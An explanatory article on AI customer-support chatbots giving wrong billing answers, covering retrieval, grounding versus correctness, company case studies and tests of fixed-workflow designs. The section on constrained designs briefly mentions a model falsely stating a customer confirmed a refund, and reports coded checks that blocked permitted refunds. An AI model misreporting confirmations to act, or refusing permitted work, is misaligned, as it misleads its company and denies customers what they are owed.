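# Wrong answers from AI customer-support chatbots about billing and payments

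## How an AI support assistant answers a billing question

An AI customer-support assistant is a chatbot or voice agent that uses a large language model to write its replies. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write a new answer to almost any question in ordinary language. Banks, shops, airlines and utilities put assistants on their websites, apps and phone lines, where customers ask how large a late fee is, when a refund will arrive or whether a payment went through. Customers may delay a payment after reading that there is still time, or stop asking for a refund after reading that none is available.

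Financial firms have taken up AI customer support quickly, by their own account. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found AI customer support in full operation at 27% of them and in pilot or development at a further 46%. Firms chose whether to take part, and those already keen on AI were probably more likely to respond. Customers mostly use other channels. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 7% had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service interaction. It also found no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022. Both findings can be true because a firm counts as an adopter once its system is live, however few customers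 use it. Neither survey isolates AI assistants in the strict sense, because "chatbot" includes older designs with no language model and "AI customer support" may include software that only staff see.

### Scripted chatbots, retrieval and tool calls

A scripted chatbot picks from replies that staff wrote in advance. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the usual designs. Some follow a decision tree, in which each menu choice leads to another menu or to a reply. Others look for keywords, so a customer who types "late fee" gets the paragraph on late fees. A scripted chatbot can give an outdated fee if nobody has revised the paragraph, but it cannot make one up. It also cannot work out how the paragraph applies to a payment made close to the deadline.

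Some scripted chatbots can also act on a customer's account. According to the CFPB, U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, which the bank launched in 2020, ran on simple rules and could transfer money and dispute transactions. A scripted chatbot therefore differs from an assistant in where its sentences come from, regardless of how much of the customer's account either can access.

The simpler kind of assistant searches the company's knowledge base, which contains the help pages and internal policy documents it has permission to use. The software adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model then writes a new reply. Searching for passages and adding them to the input is called retrieval. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) gives the example of a shop that extends its return window over the holidays. A general-purpose model is little help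 with questions about that window. The shop could write all its rules into the model's standing instructions, but overloading those instructions can make the answers worse. With retrieval, the model receives only the passages that seem relevant to the question, and staff can update a document without changing the model.

Other assistants can also make tool calls, which are requests that the model sends to another program, for example to read a balance or issue a refund. Customers increasingly expect assistants to complete tasks like these. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% told Gartner that they had used it to complete a task on their behalf, while many company chatbots still mainly answer questions. Access to the customer's actual bill gives an assistant less need to guess, but an assistant that can issue refunds can also issue the wrong refund.

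Commercial products mix these designs. The software company Intercom sells an assistant called Fin to other businesses. According to Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, Fin checks whether a pre-written reply suits the question, searches documents and customer data, and takes actions in other systems when a request requires it. Customers cannot easily tell which of these produced the answer they receive.

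### A late-fee question

In an invented example, a company sends a customer in California an $80 bill due on Monday 15 March 2027. The company charges a $10 late fee after a three-day grace period, which ends on Thursday 18 March. It treats a payment received after 5 p.m. Eastern time as arriving on the next business day.

At 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern) on 18 March, the customer opens the chat and asks whether paying now avoids the late fee. A payment made now will count as arriving on Friday 19 March, one day after the grace period ends, so the fee applies and the customer will owe $90. The customer had to pay by 2 p.m. Pacific to avoid the fee.

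The company's help page on late payments covers the grace period and the fee, but the cut-off rule is on a different page about payment processing. Anyone who had only the late-payments page would reasonably conclude that a payment on 18 March is in time.

### From message to reply

The assistant first interprets the message. According to Intercom, Fin begins by filtering out requests it should not answer, such as attempts to harvest data, and rewords unclear messages so that they are easier to search with. It also checks for conditions, such as a complaint, that trigger a preset procedure. In the late-fee case, the assistant has to identify "the late fee" as the one on the March bill and turn "now" into a date, an hour and a time zone. Meincke and Terwiesch note that a bot with fixed instructions has no representation of time, even if it can search documents. The model has no clock of its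 own, so its designers have to supply the time, for instance by having other software write it into the model's input.

In the next step, retrieval, the software compares the customer's question with short passages from the company's documents, already stored in a database, to find the closest matches. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated bank using two common ways of making this comparison. Sparse retrieval scores passages by the words they share with the question. Dense retrieval converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar. For a question about avoiding a late fee, either method is likely to rank the late-payments page highly, but it could easily miss the page on payment processing if that page never mentions late fees. Passage length also matters. Meincke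 and Terwiesch warn that long passages are too general and short ones lack detail.

For anything specific to the customer, the assistant has to consult the system of record, the database that holds the authoritative balance, due date and payment status. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and giving the details it needs, such as an account number. An ordinary program, rather than the model, runs the request and returns the result as text, such as "balance $80, due 15 March, no payment received." In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the assistant starts with 14 tools and another 51 appear only in the bank's documents, so an assistant that fails to find the right document lacks both the rule and the tool it needs.

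The model then writes the reply from one long text containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the results of any tool calls. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for more information when the evidence is insufficient. Intercom has Fin, for example, ask the customer to clarify the question if its draft falls short of a set level of certainty. In the late-fee case, a careful assistant might abstain because nothing in its input covers the hour at which a payment counts, while a less careful one would write that no fee applies.

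Many systems check the reply before the customer sees it. Meincke and Terwiesch describe an arrangement in which a second language model audits the draft and can rewrite it or send it back. This adds some delay because the auditor has to wait for the full draft. According to Intercom, Fin checks whether the draft fits the customer's question, answers it well enough, and is supported by the company's own documents. The reply "no fee applies" would do well on all three checks, because it addresses the question directly and the late-payments page supports it. Since this kind of check treats the company's content as true, it is unlikely to catch an error caused by a gap in that content or by a passage the search missed.

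The last possible step is a handoff, in which the assistant passes the conversation to a human agent. Intercom writes that Fin does this when a draft fails its safety checks. Gartner advises companies to pass along the information the chatbot has already collected so the customer doesn't have to start again. People can also review replies before they are sent or audit a batch of them afterwards, and Meincke and Terwiesch consider chatbots with no human oversight both rare and undesirable. Handoffs do not always happen when customers want them. One person complained to the CFPB that a bank's virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles" on the day a credit card payment was due. The person expected a late fee as a result. Companies often track the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent, but this could include unhelpful conversations like that one.

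### Policy questions and account questions

"How large is the late fee?" is a policy question. The rule applies to all customers, so the answer belongs in the knowledge base. "Has my payment arrived?" is an account question, and only the system of record has the answer because it depends on one customer's records. A help page contains nothing about an individual's payments, and a balance copied into a document would be out of date by the next transaction. The database may show a due date and an unpaid $80 but not what the company does about late payments. An assistant can search documents largely by matching text, but reaching customer records takes additional engineering to turn the model's requests into proper database lookups, as Meincke and Terwiesch explain.

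Many real requests require the assistant to check both the company's policy and the customer's account. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a customer who has lost a wallet asks a simulated bank to freeze a card, but the bank's policy for that card, combined with the customer's transaction history, requires the assistant to cancel it instead. The bank has 698 documents on products, procedures and tools, and an average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. These tasks are deliberately demanding, and many everyday questions need only one page.

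The late-fee question looks like a policy question but is a mixture. The grace period, the cut-off hour and the size of the fee are rules. The due date and the absence of an earlier payment are facts about one account. The current time comes from a clock. Once all of these are in hand, what remains is a short calculation. Let *d* be the day on which the payment counts: the day of receipt if the company receives it on a business day by 5 p.m. Eastern, and otherwise the next business day. The fee applies if

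*d* > due date + 3 days.

Here *d* is 19 March and the right-hand side is 18 March, so the company charges $10. A few lines of conventional code would give the same result every time. A language model can usually do this calculation too, if it has every input and applies the rules in the right order.

### Grounded answers and correct answers

An answer is grounded if the documents or records given to the model support every claim in it, and correct if it matches the company's actual rules and the customer's actual account. A grounded answer can still be incorrect, though people often assume otherwise. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, notes that computer scientists call an answer grounded if it adheres to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. That standard is too weak for lawyers, so the study uses a stricter one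 and calls an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't apply. The billing equivalent would be a reply that accurately quotes the late-fee rules for business accounts to a household customer.

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact although nothing it was given supports it. Hallucinations can be true by luck. The late-fee case yields all four combinations:

| Combination | What the model had | Reply to the customer |
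|---|---|---|
| Grounded and correct | Both help pages, the account record and the time | "A $10 fee will apply. Payments after 5 p.m. Eastern count as the next business day, and your grace period ends today." |
| Grounded but wrong | The late-payments page, the account record and the date | "No fee will apply. Your grace period runs through today." |
| Not grounded but correct | The late-payments page, the account record and the date | "A $10 fee will apply, because payments after 5 p.m. Eastern count as the next business day." The model had no source for the cut-off; it guessed a common practice, and the guess was right. |
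| Not grounded and wrong | The late-payments page, the account record and the date | "No fee will apply, because we waive the first late fee each year." The company has no such waiver. |

A reply that matches the retrieved page but is wrong is hard for a company to catch, because a reviewer who compares the two will find no discrepancy. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that retrieved documents can be stale, irrelevant or incomplete, and recommends measuring whether they are sufficient to support the claims in the answer. In the experiments in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they had otherwise answered correctly, and putting dates on the documents did little to prevent this.

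*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested systems that help a model recall long conversations, and measured separately whether answers were correct and whether the source material supported them. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, checked for support without seeing whether each answer had been marked correct. With one system, NEMORI, 62.2% of answers were fully supported, but only 55.4% were both fully supported and correct, so about one in nine fully supported answers was incorrect. The rate for billing questions could be quite different because it depends on how complete a company's help pages are.

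### Three views of what to entrust to an assistant

Opinion on how far to trust assistants with billing and payment questions falls into roughly three camps. The first would let assistants answer them, given good documents, access to account records and sensible checks. For the Californian customer, that would mean making sure the model receives the cut-off rule and the time. The second would let the model handle the conversation but take fees, dates and balances from fixed systems, so a conventional program would work out whether the $10 is due and the model would only pass on the result. The third gives priority to guaranteed access to a person, who can look into a doubtful answer and perhaps waive the fee. Customers seem to sympathise with this view, as 87% told Gartner that access to a human agent is essential when companies use generative AI in customer service.

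A company could adopt all three at once, and some of the disagreement is about emphasis and expense. The rest is largely about facts. If most wrong answers come from missing documents, better documents will prevent them, but if models also misapply rules they have been given, the case for fixed systems is stronger. Much also depends on how accurate assistants are in tests and whether monitoring catches their mistakes in live service. Human agents also make mistakes and keep customers waiting, so the harm from an assistant's errors needs to be compared with the harm from human errors and delays. Someone also has to cover the $10 when the customer in California pays at 3 p.m. because of a wrong reply.

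## The case for letting assistants answer billing and payment questions

People who would let assistants answer billing questions point out that customers now often face a queue, a closed phone line or a help page they have to find for themselves. An assistant can reply at any hour in the customer's own language, and each extra question costs the company very little. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), who work for the bank Nubank, see a chance for its assistants to "resolve complex issues end-to-end" and leave staff free for the hardest problems.

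Supporters argue that a well-equipped assistant will give customers better service overall than they would otherwise get, even if some of its answers are wrong.

### What the companies claim

The best-known figures come from Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built with OpenAI, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, worked around the clock in more than 35 languages, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in its finances.

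Speed matters more for payments than for most shopping questions because payments have deadlines. If the Californian customer had asked at 1:55 p.m. Pacific, a correct answer in two minutes would have left time to pay before the 2 p.m. cut-off, while one that took 11 minutes would have come too late.

Klarna took these figures from its own records of one month, and its assistant and human agents probably answered different questions. The assistant tends to resolve the easy requests, so its chats are short and human agents get the slow cases. The 700-agent figure also depends on assumptions. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents. Klarna presumably assumed that agents handle several chats at once, or included waiting time in the 11 minutes.

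Klarna called its assistant "more accurate in errand resolution" and pointed to a 25% drop in repeat inquiries. The Decoder reported this as a 25% fall in the error rate, which is a different measure. Customers come back less often when the answer was right, but also when they give up or believe a wrong answer. For example, a customer wrongly told that no late fee applies has no reason to return until the fee appears on the next bill.

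There is better evidence that having an assistant available helps. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised experiments with a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. Shoppers had previously had no live support for questions before a purchase. Giving them an assistant raised sales by 16.3%, and product returns and ratings did not get worse. When the retailer used AI to translate live chats, but not to answer questions, customers' reported satisfaction rose by 5.2%. Sales are a poor guide to whether an assistant gets a refund deadline right, but the sales result suggests that the gain is largest where customers would otherwise have no live support.

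Assistants could explain billing rules more consistently than a large staff, though this argument rests on how assistants work rather than on measured results. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). It is hard to get that many people to explain a refund rule the same way, but an assistant can use one set of instructions and documents for every customer. Its answers can still differ, because the model writes each one anew and two wordings of a question may retrieve different passages.

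A single source of rules also makes a known error easier to correct. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology company T-Tech looked for gaps in the documents and records available to its assistant. A language model compared them with 8,680 factual claims in old replies by human operators. About a quarter of the claims lacked full support, and around half of those gaps concerned missing or incomplete customer records. Editors used such findings to add missing rules, and developers used them to give the assistant access to more data. However, a single source also means that one mistaken document can mislead every customer who asks about the subject.

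Companies can also improve an assistant by changing its underlying model. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports how Nubank did this with the assistant that handles questions about cards. Staff first tested candidate models on simulated customers, which made the development and release cycle 4.8 times faster. In a live test, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points. Customers' willingness to recommend the service did not change significantly. This is good evidence that newer models can resolve more requests, but it doesn't show whether their answers were more often correct.

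### Field studies of assistants serving customers

Randomised tests can separate an assistant's effect from other changes more easily than a comparison of the months before and after its launch. Several companies have run such tests, though company staff helped write all the studies below.

Wang and colleagues studied 647 Taobao service workers in August 2024. Of these, 302, chosen at random, supervised an assistant that handled standard requests, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Stoianov and colleagues randomly gave T-Tech customers either a new assistant or the existing scripted chatbot for eight days. The customers' questions were about the size of referral bonuses, when the company pays them and who qualifies. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested a different T-Tech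 system, which learned from human operators' clicks and messages. They compared it with human-only service for a week, with about 15,500 customers in each group. Gupta and colleagues compared five assistants at Nubank, including one for overdue debt and one for credit limits, with earlier arrangements.

| Study | Compared with | Resolution | Satisfaction | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human workers | No significant change in repeat contacts within seven days | Down 0.41 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |
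| Stoianov and colleagues | Scripted chatbot | 80.8% of conversations closed without a human, against 63.3% | No significant change | Errors of any kind in 9.3% of reviewed interactions, against 25.9% |
| Borovkov and colleagues | Human operators | 45% of sessions completed without an operator | Not a reported outcome | No significant difference in blind ratings |
| Gupta and colleagues | Earlier assistants or support systems | Self-service up in four of five cases | Recommendation score up by 4.5 to 40 points | Fewer failures according to LLM judges |

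The T-Tech referral study comes closest to billing questions, and its resolution figures are more convincing than a containment rate alone. The share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so it is unlikely that the assistant was just making people give up.

Its error figures need more care. Assessors did not know which system had produced the conversations they reviewed, which is a strength. But most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Unrelated advice was slightly more common with the assistant, at 6.6% against 4.4%, though this difference could be chance. The overall improvement therefore has more to do with relevance than with whether the assistant got a bonus or a date right.

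An earlier nine-day trial of the same assistant is more informative about factual accuracy. Assessors checked statements about details such as amounts, deadlines and eligibility against the documents and records the assistant had seen, and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure how many answers were wrong. In the later test, assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments. After the full launch, they recorded errors of some kind in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, although the mix of questions may have changed by then.

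Borovkov and colleagues made the more ambitious comparison, with human operators. The time operators spent per customer fell by 39%, and blind reviewers who scored each resolution for correctness found no significant difference. This is about the best evidence for letting assistants answer these questions, but it doesn't show that there was no difference, and operators still approved the riskier steps. Before T-Tech let the system act alone, operators had accepted about 87% of the clicks it proposed but only 51% of its messages to customers. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste.

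At Taobao, chats of the type the assistant could handle became about 15% shorter (the paper's figure of 16.8% is a logarithmic estimate read as a percentage), but customer ratings fell. Human agents took over in 65% of the chats that the assistant began. Chats the assistant handled alone were about half as long as similar ones handled by people, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they rated these chats 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the assistant's style of communication.

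Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and repeat contacts rose significantly when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. But workers with an assistant got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they could give those customers more attention. The assistant dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

Nubank's customers were less satisfied with its AI assistants than with human experts, and the size of the gap depended on the subject. Gupta and colleagues measure satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage critical of it. Four of the five assistants scored between about 1 and 10 points below human experts. The debt assistant, which helps customers with overdue loans, scored 23.6 points below. Human experts receive the conversations that assistants pass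 on, so the two groups faced different customers, and the true gap could be larger or smaller. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial registered to run from March to October 2026, would avoid this problem by hiring students to bring scripted requests to both an AI agent and human workers.

### Klarna's return to hiring people

Critics of this view often cite Klarna's later history. According to Gizmodo, the company's total headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to natural attrition. Then in May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna would invest in human support. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Gizmodo concluded that the assistant had been doing the work of "700 really bad agents". Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research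 firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

Klarna described a smaller change. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and said "we're very much still AI-first". Klarna had always used human agents too, and several thousand had worked alongside the assistant, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. Siemiatkowski planned to replace those outsourced agents with people who log in and work remotely, in what he called "an Uber-type of setup", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He also wanted customers to know that there would "be always a human if you want".

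If the remedy was to replace outsourced agents with better ones, part of the quality problem may have come from cheap human support rather than the assistant. This is hard to confirm because "lower quality" is not a measurement. The remark seems to conflict with the 2024 claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, but both could be true if the assistant handled simple requests well while customers with difficult ones struggled to get good help. Siemiatkowski attributed the change to cost and quality in general, not to wrong answers about payments.

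Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In an earnings call on the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. In November 2026 the company announced a personal assistant that handles returns, bookings and purchases (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna therefore probably does not regard the original assistant as a failure, though it seems to have given up the idea that savings alone show the service is good enough.

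### Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a more embarrassing reversal. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with a voice bot on its inbound inquiries line. The bot's job was to triage calls, and although reports call it AI-powered, a large language model may not have written its replies. A bank spokesman made the familiar argument that automating simple queries was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help" (Cyber Daily, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025).

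The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, staff told the union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank backed down and offered the 45 employees a choice of staying, moving to another role or leaving. Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025) reports that the bank said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased, and that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff.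 Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused the bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

The dispute was about staffing, and neither side's case depended on the bot giving customers wrong answers. It counts against the argument from cost, because the bank declared jobs redundant before it could be confident that the work had gone away. It does not show that the bot was useless, though. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that "the opposite happened" to the expected reduction, but a bot could take 2,000 calls a week off human agents while calls rose by more than that for other reasons. To know whether the bot helped, one would need to know how many calls staff would have received in the same weeks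 without it. The union complained that the bank had not been transparent about call volumes, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

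## The case for taking fees, dates and balances from fixed systems

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course mainly over cost, staffing and general quality. Other companies have a narrower concern about whether a language model should write the amount in a billing answer at all. They prefer to take amounts, dates and rules from the system of record, conventional programs or staff-approved wording.

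Language models are good at recognising the many ways customers ask about a late fee, but only one answer is right. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) calls it "a category error" to give a probabilistic system steps that have to run exactly as specified. The paper adds that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten steps right only about 90% of the time. Compounding matters much less when the model is more accurate. At 99.99% per step, it would get ten steps right 99.9% of the time, which may be better than a tired human agent. The case for fixed systems therefore depends on how often models go wrong and what the alternative costs.

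### Banks that restrict the model

Bank of America goes furthest with Erica, a scripted chatbot that matches each question to one of more than 700 "intents" with approved answers or actions. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, explained why in American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. He put the best language models at 98% free of hallucination and answered no to his own question, "Can I be wrong 2% in telling a customer something?"

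Besides citing accuracy, Gopalkrishnan called a large model "overkill" for short questions. An outside analyst told American Banker that Bank of America had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars connecting Erica to its data, so a bank without that investment might choose differently. A scripted chatbot can also fail to give a useful answer. Bank of America (2025) reported that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, so up to 2% do not. Failing to find an answer is less harmful than being given a false one, but the figure does not measure how often Erica answers the wrong question.

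The bank does use generative AI to assist employees, who then deal with the customer themselves. More than 18,000 service representatives have a tool that summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps, according to *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026).

Wells Fargo gives a language model a small part in customer conversations. As VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions* describes it, the bank's software first removes personal details from the customer's message. A Google model then identifies the request and what it refers to, such as a savings account, and the bank's own systems do everything else. The model never receives the balance, which also helps protect the customer's privacy. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant* reports that the assistant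 has since passed a billion interactions, but that number measures use rather than accuracy.

### Salesforce's change of emphasis

The business software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product for building assistants. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. The company also struggled with "drift", in which an assistant loses track of its task when a customer asks a distracting question.

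Salesforce disputed that it had lost trust in the models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the aim was to combine flexible conversation with exact execution. But he also said that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) similarly states that "[b]usinesses cannot hallucinate a financial transaction."

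The two accounts differ mostly in tone, since fixed logic takes over the critical steps in both. The change began before the December report. In October, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) covered Agent Script, a new Salesforce language meant to give companies "more determinism and more control". Salesforce profits from selling that control, so its statements are weak evidence that the new design works. They are better evidence that the old design disappointed some customers, because a vendor has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

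### How the designs work

In the most restrictive design, the model picks an intent, such as "size of late fee", and the software sends an approved reply that staff wrote in advance. Rasa's software for building assistants works this way by default. Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* promises "zero hallucination" because the assistant sends only human-authored responses. That promise covers the wording of a reply, but not whether the reply suits the question.

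Approved text is enough for many policy questions, but account questions need a template, which is approved text with gaps. For "Your balance is [amount], due on [date]", a program looks up both values in the system of record and inserts them. If the answer requires a calculation, a rules program does it first, using ordinary code that contains the company's grace periods, cut-off times and fees.

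A fixed workflow controls what the assistant does as well as what it writes. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Rasa in which the model translates the conversation into commands and conventional code carries out the business logic. For a refund, the code might identify the customer, find the payment, check eligibility, ask for confirmation and only then send the money. In *Going Beyond the LLM Hype*, their colleague Nichol (2024) criticises the alternative, in which an assistant works out the company's procedures afresh in every conversation.

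Companies can also have a program check each of the model's proposed tool calls before it runs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *LEANGUARD*. It looks up the facts itself, so the model cannot get a refund approved just by stating that the customer has confirmed it.

For larger sums, the software can wait for a person's approval. A company might let its assistant issue refunds of up to $50 and send anything larger to a human agent, who sees the request and the customer's records before deciding. It would also need a limit on total refunds, because a hundred wrong refunds of $40 cost more than one of $1,000. Big US banks similarly let customers' third-party AI agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Approval limits mostly protect the company, though, because when an assistant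 wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, there is no payment for anyone to approve.

### The late-fee question with a template and a rules program

The Californian customer asks at 3 p.m. Pacific time on 18 March whether paying now avoids the late fee. A design with a template and a rules program would divide the work like this:

| Part | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Matches the message to an intent and identifies the bill | "Late fee if paid now", March bill |
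| Account lookup | Reads the system of record | $80 due 15 March, no payment received |
| Clock | Supplies the time in the company's time zone | 6 p.m. Eastern, 18 March |
| Rules program | Applies the cut-off, the grace period and the fee | Payment counts on 19 March; $10 fee; $90 in total |
| Template | Puts the results into approved wording | "If you pay now, your payment will count as arriving on 19 March. Your grace period ends on 18 March, so a $10 late fee will apply and you will owe $90." |

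The model supplies two labels and handles none of the figures. A programmer has already put the 5 p.m. cut-off into the code, so the answer no longer depends on a search finding the page about payment processing.

However, a programmer who had read only the late-payments page would have left out the cut-off. The company has a good chance of finding this mistake before launch if it runs the program on old payments and compares the results with the fees it charged. Better still, the assistant could call the program that the billing system uses to charge the fee, so that the reply and the bill would agree.

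### Tests of constrained and free-form designs

No published test appears to compare these designs on billing questions. The closest experiments use simulated customers and mostly measure whether an assistant takes the right actions, not whether it states the right amount.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One version of the assistant received the whole procedure at the start. The other received one step at a time from software that used each result to choose the next step. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of details, such as an applicant's number, that the assistant entered correctly.

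With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the step-by-step version raised the average score from 0.564 to 0.717. The score barely changed when everything went normally (from 0.871 to 0.873), but it rose when a tool failed (from 0.511 to 0.857) or the customer left out necessary information (from 0.309 to 0.530). So the workflow helped most by stopping the model from continuing when it should have waited. The models date from 2024, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs such workflows for its clients' contact centres.

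Fixed procedures also helped a newer model, GPT 5.4. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned written company policies into flow charts and had a second language model tell the assistant which step came next. Average pass^4, the probability of completing the same task correctly in all four attempts, rose from 0.42 to 0.62 across airline, shopping and telecoms tasks. Telecoms, where the order of steps matters most, improved from 0.19 to 0.61, while shopping barely changed. Because a language model did the guiding, this result supports fixed procedures more than it supports replacing models with code.

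On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues also tested checks written in ordinary code. With the checks, the success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks that required preventing a forbidden change, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that required making a permitted one. The share of permitted changes completed in all four attempts was 19.2% with or without the checks. For a billing assistant, a similar result would mean fewer improper refunds but more customers not getting refunds they are owed.

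That drawback is not inevitable. Sankar and colleagues tested their checking program with five smaller models on the same three kinds of task. Without it, the assistants made at least 33 tool calls that the coded rules forbade. With it they made none, as expected, since the program blocks such calls. The more useful finding is that task success did not change significantly when the program explained its refusals to the model (70.9% against 72.7%). An LLM judge still flagged 6.5% of conversations for breaking company policy, down from 9.7%. The judge can be mistaken, but it also covered rules that nobody had put into code.

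The most striking result comes from travel planning. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), code controlled every step of the task and used the model only for limited jobs. The success rate was 35.56%, against 18% for the best earlier system using the same model, and the number of broken constraints fell from 275 to 11. Planning a trip is quite unlike answering a customer, but keeping to a list of constraints resembles applying several billing rules at once.

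### Wrong templates, upkeep and unexpected questions

A system that sends fixed answers can still choose the wrong one. A customer who asks "Will I be charged for paying late?" might receive the template on the size of the fee, which is accurate but doesn't settle whether the fee applies. Choosing correctly can be hard. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for the bank NatWest that sends reports of fraud and disputed payments to the right team. It classified past cases 30.6% more accurately, which they credit to well-aimed follow-up questions, so customers' opening messages are probably often too vague to classify. Defenders of templates can reply that customers can help the system choose. Erica shows people who type a question a list of common ones to choose from, and asks them to confirm the details before it sends a payment.

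Templates can also leave out a condition. "No fee will apply if you pay today" is misleading at 1 p.m. Pacific on 18 March, because it is only true until 2 p.m. But a lawyer can review a template before any customer sees it, which isn't possible with free-form answers because the model writes them only when a customer asks.

Upkeep is a more serious difficulty. Bank of America had updated Erica 75,000 times by August 2025, or roughly 29 times a day since its launch in 2018. Builders can also overlook parts of a policy. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which covers the building of support agents, describes an agent that passed all ten of its builder's own tests but failed two-fifths of a hidden set, on parts of the policy that the builder's tests had not covered.

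However, a company that charges late fees by computer already maintains the rules in code, and a free-form assistant also needs up-to-date help pages. Writing the rules may not be a huge job either. Sankar and colleagues covered the enforceable policies of three simulated companies in 583 lines, which software drafted from the written policies and people then corrected.

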